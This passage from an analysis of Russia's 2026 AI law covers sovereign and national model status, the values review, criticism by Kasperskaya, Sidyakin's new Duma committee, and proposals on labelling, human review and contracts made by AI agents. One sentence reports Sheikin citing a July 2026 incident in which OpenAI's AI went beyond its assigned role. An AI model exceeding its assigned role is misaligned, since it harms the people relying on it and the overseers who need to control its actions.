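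Both must also pass a review for compliance with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". LINUX.ORG.RU's *Госдума России приняла закон* (2026) calls this perhaps the law's most unusual provision, because it requires a review of what is in effect a set of numbers. Examiners can't read a model's values off its parameters, so they will probably have to ask it questions and judge the answers. The result would depend on the questions, and a model can answer the same question differently on different days. The law leaves the procedure to the government, which will have to decide who sets the test, how many bad answers a model may give and whether each update to a model needs a new review.

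In return, developers can receive financial, property, guarantee and information support, and can train their models on data from certain state information systems. The government can also create demand for their products by naming cases in which customers may use only sovereign or national models. The bill's explanatory note gives state information systems as the main example, but Thotahewage and Tarasenko point out that the list could be longer.

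The general provisions took effect on 1 September 2026. The rules on labelling, training data and developers' duties follow on 1 March 2027, as does the government's power to reserve uses for Russian models. Under the transition for existing systems, a ministry running DeepSeek on servers in Moscow on 1 March 2027 may continue until 1 September 2032, even if the government reserves that use. A ministry that installed DeepSeek in April 2027 would not have this protection.

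### Applying the categories to GigaChat and Yandex's model

Most of the well-known Russian models build on Chinese ones. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) reports that Novaya Gazeta Europe tested several and concluded that those of Yandex, T-Bank, the phone company MTS and the online shop Wildberries all use Qwen, a model by China's Alibaba. The exception was GigaChat, from the state-run bank Sber. Yandex confirms in its own documentation that it started training from Qwen's weights (parameters) rather than random ones. Using the weights of Qwen3-235B made a full training cycle for its Alice AI model about ten times shorter.

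Yandex's model therefore can't qualify as sovereign, because its initial weights came from Alibaba and Yandex can't reproduce the training that produced them. It has a good chance of qualifying as national, since Qwen is available under an open licence and Yandex's further training changed the weights. The main doubt is over its structure, because a developer that starts from another model's weights normally keeps most of that model's structure, which in this case Alibaba designed. Yandex could fail if the government requires the Russian developer to determine the structure itself, but it should pass if substantial modification is enough and it also meets the conditions on ownership, data centres and values.

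GigaChat is the best candidate for sovereign status. According to bne IntelliNews, its developers say DeepSeek V3 "inspired" it. Learning from a published design is different from starting with someone else's weights, and Sber could still repeat the whole process itself. State control of Sber should settle the question of ownership. But Novaya Gazeta's testers found that GigaChat failed some basic tasks. If the government reserved a use for sovereign models, customers for that use might be limited to a single supplier that isn't the best available.

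The March draft required every stage of training to take place in Russia, so models built on Qwen would have had neither status. With the separate national category, most of the Russian industry could qualify for state support. It also means that "national" models will depend on Chinese companies continuing to release their work openly.

### Kasperskaya's criticism and Boyarsky's defence

Natalya Kasperskaya, president of the software company InfoWatch and a prominent IT lobbyist, attacked the law on her Telegram channel. In passages quoted by bne IntelliNews, she called it declarative and inconsistent in its terms, and said it gave the government too much power, ignored security and offered citizens' rights almost no protection. She also said it would cement the monopoly of Sber and Yandex and lead to the collapse of the domestic industry.

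She is largely right about vagueness. Pashchenko had already criticised the March draft for leaving its key rules to subordinate acts, and the adopted law leaves even more to them. The government will decide what makes a model national, how to test its values, what support it gets and where customers must use it. A company deciding today whether to build on Qwen or start from scratch can't tell from the law which choice will be more profitable.

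Her complaint about rights is accurate for this law but less so for Russian law as a whole. The rights to an explanation, to human review and to refuse AI disappeared with the March draft. However, the personal data law already prohibits decisions with legal consequences for a person if they are based solely on automated processing of that person's data, unless the person agrees in writing. BGP considered that rule stronger than the one the ministry had proposed. More was lost on security. Developers of sovereign and national models must take protective measures, but the AI law doesn't list any, and the register of trusted models, with its checks by the FSB and FSTEC, is gone. InfoWatch sells security software and would gain from stricter requirements, but that doesn't make the omission less serious.

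Her prediction of a monopoly has some independent support. Firm.One, a law firm, argues in *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026) that the market is already hard to enter, and that state support and reserved uses could give the favoured developers a dominant position under competition law. But the law doesn't reserve anything for Sber and Yandex by name. T-Bank and MTS could apply with models based on Qwen, and a smaller firm could rent space in a Russian-owned data centre instead of building one. A monopoly is most likely if the government reserves many uses for sovereign models, because few companies can afford to train a large model from scratch.

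Boyarsky defended the bill on different grounds. Presenting it, he described a "race not only between services, but between countries", and named China, the United States and Russia as the three competitors. This is an argument for supporting Russian developers quickly, and it leaves Kasperskaya's points about rights and security unanswered. It also overstates Russia's position. bne IntelliNews puts the combined AI hardware budget of all Russian companies at $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion, against planned capital spending in 2026 of at least $635 billion by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. A country that far behind may have good reason to help its developers, but the law itself provides no money, so the support it promises depends on what the government later commits.

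Vyacheslav Volodin, the Duma's speaker, answered the charge of vagueness more directly. He said the government would fill in the framework through subordinate acts so as not to lose time, Российская газета reported. He added that the Duma would keep oversight and would have to return to the law's main provisions before the end of the year, according to the chamber's own report, *Принят закон о развитии технологий искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026).

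## A new AI committee and proposals to amend the law, August to December 2026

Less than a month after the president signed the AI law, two groups each proposed making the labelling of AI-made content mandatory. From 1 March 2027, the law requires providers and large platforms only to let users label such content.

### Two plans for compulsory labels

A working group of the Codification Council, whose criticism had helped reshape the AI law in the spring, drafted amendments to that law and to the Civil Code. The amendments would require people to label the images, audio and video they make with AI models, in a format set by the state, according to CNews's *Российских пользователей обяжут маркировать материалы, созданные нейросетями* (2026).

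Four deputies of the Communist faction, Nina Ostanina, Sergey Obukhov, Alexey Kornienko and Mikhail Matveev, introduced the other proposal, bill No. 1317978-8, on 17 August. It would put the duty to label on whoever gives people access to a large foundation model. It covers any "information material" created or changed with such a model, and the government would decide what the label contains and where it goes, as Парламентская газета reported. The sponsors want to protect people from disinformation and reduce crime committed with AI-made material, according to РИА Новости in *В Госдуму внесен проект о маркировке ИИ контента* (2026).

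If a man makes a birthday video with GigaChat and posts it on VK, the working group would require him to label it, while the Communist deputies' bill would require Sber to label it before he receives the file. Sber could label every video automatically, whereas a rule for users depends on millions of people remembering it. The bill also deals with Gorelkin's objection in June that an earlier bill did not settle who must apply the label or at what stage.

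It does less to address his complaint that labels would be everywhere. "Information material" appears to include text, so an email tidied up with a chatbot might need a notice. The working group avoids this by leaving text out. The bill would also not cover people who run an open model on their own computers, because nobody provides them with access.

Neither plan has a penalty yet. The working group has left liability undefined. The bill amends only the AI law, which contains no penalties, so fines would need a separate change to the Code of Administrative Offences. Experts quoted by CNews doubted that compulsory labels would work against deepfakes. Those interviewed in July for BFM.ru's *Маркировку ИИ-контента в России сделают добровольной* (2026) had similar doubts about voluntary labels but thought they might encourage self-regulation. Both proposals came more than six months before the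 voluntary label was due to start, though there is a case for seeing how many people use it before replacing it.

The working group's choice to amend the Civil Code also matters for copyright, because the Code contains Russia's copyright rules. The AI law does not settle whether anyone is the author of a work made by AI. Given the Council's objections in the spring, any rule it writes will probably be based on a person's creative contribution.

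By early December there was no report of a Duma vote on either text. The working group's draft seems more likely to become law, because the government has already given way to the Council once and the Duma rejected a broad labelling duty in June. But the Council has no right to introduce bills, so the government, the president or a member of parliament would have to introduce the draft.

### Sidyakin's committee

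Voters elected a new Duma on 18–20 September. At its first sitting, on 30 September, it created a committee on digital development and artificial intelligence and made Alexander Sidyakin of United Russia its chair. The committee will handle regulation of AI, digital platforms, online marketplaces and unmanned vehicles, according to Кашеварова (2026), in *В Госдуме IX созыва создали комитет по ИИ и цифровому развитию*.

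Sidyakin is better known as a party organiser than as a technology specialist. He has run United Russia's central executive committee since 2021. In 2012 he was a main author of the "foreign agents" bill, which applied that label to politically active, foreign-funded non-profits, and he helped initiate a steep rise in fines for breaking protest rules, as Meduza recalled when the party nominated him. His position in the party could help him get bills through, as United Russia chairs 20 of the Duma's 34 committees.

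Boyarsky kept the information policy committee, and Ведомости reported on 13 October that Gorelkin remained its first deputy chair. Boyarsky publicly supported losing part of his field. He told Кондратьева (2026), in *В Госдуме сообщили о разделе сфер работы информационного и цифрового комитетов*, that AI was a large enough task for the state to deserve its own committee. His own would still cover telecommunications, the media and personal data, among other things. He expected some overlap because AI was entering every field, but was sure the two committees would work well together.

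The overlap will be considerable and involves more than two committees. The Duma also split its old committee on legislation, giving civil law to Pavel Krasheninnikov and criminal law to Yuri Petrov, according to Агентство «Москва» in *Госдума избрала председателей комитетов* (2026). A change to the AI law would naturally go to Sidyakin, a change to copyright to Krasheninnikov, heavier sentences for deepfakes to Petrov, and limits on automated decisions about people's personal data to Boyarsky. The working group's draft amends both the AI law and the Civil Code, so it already falls within the fields of both Sidyakin's and Krasheninnikov's committees.

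Sidyakin has so far spoken more about supporting AI than restricting it. In an interview on 29 October, he promised tax breaks and other preferences for sovereign models, according to Афонина (2026), *«Шаг назад!» В Комитете Госдумы по ИИ выступили против запрета нейросетей для детей*. His committee cannot deliver these on its own, because under the Constitution members of parliament may introduce a bill on tax exemptions only with an opinion from the government.

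He also argued that officials who used Russian models would be less likely to send confidential documents outside protected systems. This is a good reason to control where a model runs, but a weaker reason to care who trained it. A ministry that runs DeepSeek on its own servers in Moscow does not have to send its documents to China. The danger comes from officials pasting confidential documents into outside chatbots, which Sidyakin said officials and deputies needed to learn not to do.

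He opposed banning children from using neural networks and said that parents, more than the state, should decide how much a child uses them. The education ministry's recommendations to schools are stricter: younger pupils should not work with AI on their own, older ones need a teacher's agreement, and nobody may use it in exams.

The committee plans to stop using paper and build an AI agent to track proposals for new laws. Deputies can already search the Duma's database of bills with automated tools. The agent would also track ideas from experts, the government and the regions that have not yet become bills, according to Лысенко (2026), in *Бумаги больше не будет*. This could warn deputies earlier of what ministries are preparing, which would have been useful before the hurried readings in July. But a summary of a ministry's plans would not give deputies more time to change those plans. Anton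 Nemkin, the committee's first deputy chair, said that AI could help deputies prepare documents and analyse information but would not pass laws for them.

### Proposals from Gorelkin and Sheikin

Gorelkin and Sheikin made their proposals that autumn in speeches and comments to the press. Of the ideas in the table, only the Communist deputies' was a bill before the Duma.

| Proposal | Who put it forward | Form |
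|---|---|---|
| Providers of large models must label content | Four Communist deputies | Bill introduced on 17 August |
| Users must label images, audio and video | Codification Council working group | Draft amendments, August |
| Models should fit Russia's "cultural code" | Gorelkin | Forum speech, 2 September |
| Heavier penalties for some crimes committed with AI | Interior Ministry, with Sheikin's conditional support | Amendments in preparation, September |
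| Rules for contracts made by AI agents | Sheikin | Round-table speech, 29 September |
| Right to have a person review AI decisions | Gorelkin | Press statement, 19 October |

**Human review.** Gorelkin wants organisations to warn people in advance that an algorithm will help assess them, and to let them ask for a person to check the result. Organisations would have to reply within 30 days. He named dismissals, loan applications and welfare benefits as the most important cases. He would also forbid staff from simply accepting the program's result, and would require the responsible employee to explain the decision briefly in writing, according to RT's *Депутат Горелкин предложил защитить россиян от решений, принятых ИИ* (2026), citing Gazeta.Ru.

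Part of this revives the ministry's March draft. At present a bank can avoid the personal data law's limits on fully automated decisions by having an employee click "confirm" on each refusal. Gorelkin's ban on simply agreeing is aimed at this practice. It would be hard to enforce, because an employee with many refusals to explain could copy the same explanation into each one or ask a chatbot to write them. Inspectors could look for identical explanations or check how often employees overrule the program. If employees almost never do, the review is probably a formality.

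The 30-day review period would suit a loan decision better than a dismissal, because the Labour Code gives an employee one month to challenge a dismissal in court. Someone who waited for the employer's review could lose nearly all of that time. A bill would need to pause the court deadline during the review or require a faster answer. According to the same RT report, the Duma is considering a separate law to divide liability for AI errors among the employee, the organisation and the model's creator, a subject the government had put off in June.

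**Contracts made by AI agents.** Sheikin told a Federation Council round table that Russia had to settle the legal force of deals made by AI agents, the limits of the agents' authority, liability for what they do, and requirements for safety and certification. *Сенатор Шейкин* (Литвинов, 2026) reports that he referred to an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's AI went beyond its assigned role. He did not offer a draft text.

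An ordinary mistake shows why the first two matters are difficult. Suppose a shop tells its purchasing program to order 1,000 lamps and it orders 10,000. If the law treats the program as a tool, like a fax machine, the shop has ordered 10,000 lamps and must pay or persuade a court that there was a material mistake. If the law treats it more like an employee with limited authority, the supplier bears more of the risk. Under the Civil Code, human representatives who exceed their authority become a party to the deal themselves unless the person they represent approves it. A program cannot own lamps or pay for them, so applying this rule to it would leave the supplier with nobody to sue.

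Treating the agent as a tool is simpler and gives the shop a reason to set spending limits. But it is harsh on the shop when the developer caused the error, so the shop would need a workable claim against the developer. The supplier could also be at fault if it noticed the order was ten times larger than usual and shipped it anyway.

The idea of a heavier penalty for defamation with AI came from the Interior Ministry. In September, Sergei Kalinin, a senior official in its cybercrime department, proposed heavier penalties for using AI in defamation, malicious software offences and unlawful access to computer information, as reported by Рахубовская (2026) in *В МВД предложили сделать использование ИИ отягчающим обстоятельством при клевете*. President Putin had asked officials in April 2025 to study whether using AI in a crime should be an aggravating circumstance.

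Sheikin called the idea of making AI use an aggravating factor in defamation broadly justified. But he said the penalty should rise only if AI was directly connected with the crime and increased its scale or the harm, and that the law should make clear how investigators would prove this. He would not make a final judgment until there was a draft text, according to Грудцинов (2026), in *Сенатор Шейкин оценил идею сделать применение ИИ отягчающим фактором при клевете*.

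His conditions would cover someone who uses AI to spread a false accusation of theft through hundreds of invented witnesses, but not a man who falsely accuses a neighbour and uses a chatbot only to correct his spelling. However, the Criminal Code already punishes defamation more heavily when it is public and online, which accounts for some of the extra reach. Proof is the harder condition to meet because text rarely shows reliably how someone wrote it, so investigators would often need records from the AI provider. Sheikin wants better cooperation with digital platforms and more forensic specialists, but neither would help much if the offender had used a foreign service or a model on his own laptop.

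### The values test and the March deadline

In August, officials planned to have testing laboratories review sovereign and national models for legality and traditional values, according to BFM.ru in *В России ИИ можно будет проверить на духовность и нравственность* (2026). The test would be voluntary, but a developer would need a favourable result to receive state support and take part in state purchasing. Companies that depend on government contracts would therefore have to take it in practice.

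At the Eastern Economic Forum on 2 September, Gorelkin described how he thought national models should be tested. He said a national model should fit Russia's "cultural code" and worldview, know its memes and understand its humour, as reported by Кадиева (2026) in *Депутат Горелкин*. He asked for a single, transparent procedure with intellectual honesty as one of its main criteria, so that models answer clearly on any subject without memorised phrases or crude blocks.

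The statute does not mention humour or memes, and neither does the 2022 presidential decree that lists Russia's traditional values, among them patriotism, a strong family, human rights and historical memory. Examiners could test a model's knowledge of Russian jokes, but refusing it state support for not knowing one would have little basis in law. Memes also date quickly, so a model that passed in March could be out of date by the summer.

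Honesty on every subject is a better criterion, but it would be much harder to apply in Russia, where courts have convicted people for statements about the war in Ukraine that contradicted the Defence Ministry's. A model that repeated such a statement could fail the legal part of the review, and one that refused to discuss the war would fail Gorelkin's test. Developers will choose refusal if they lose their status for an illegal answer but face no penalty for an evasive one.

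Sidyakin said in late October that he expected an act on the procedure soon. The Ministry of Digital Development's draft decree appeared on the government's portal for draft legislation a month later, as TV Rain reported on 30 November in *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026). The draft sets rules for confirming that large foundation models comply with Russian law and traditional values. Most of the law's remaining provisions were to take effect three months later.

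Companies must have their label options and ownership notices ready by 1 March 2027. The government's most urgent act is the values procedure, because no model can obtain either status without it. Developers of national models also need to know which "essential characteristics" they must determine themselves. If that decision comes late, a company such as Yandex could spend the winter preparing an application for a model that turns out not to qualify.

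From March, the law allows the government to reserve uses for Russian models, but the government can wait longer before doing so. Andrey Svintsov, a deputy chair of the information policy committee in the previous Duma, said in August that civil servants would be able to use only vetted models, especially in sensitive work, according to Парламентская газета. If the government imposed such a rule before any model had passed the review, a ministry that needed a new system could not lawfully install one.
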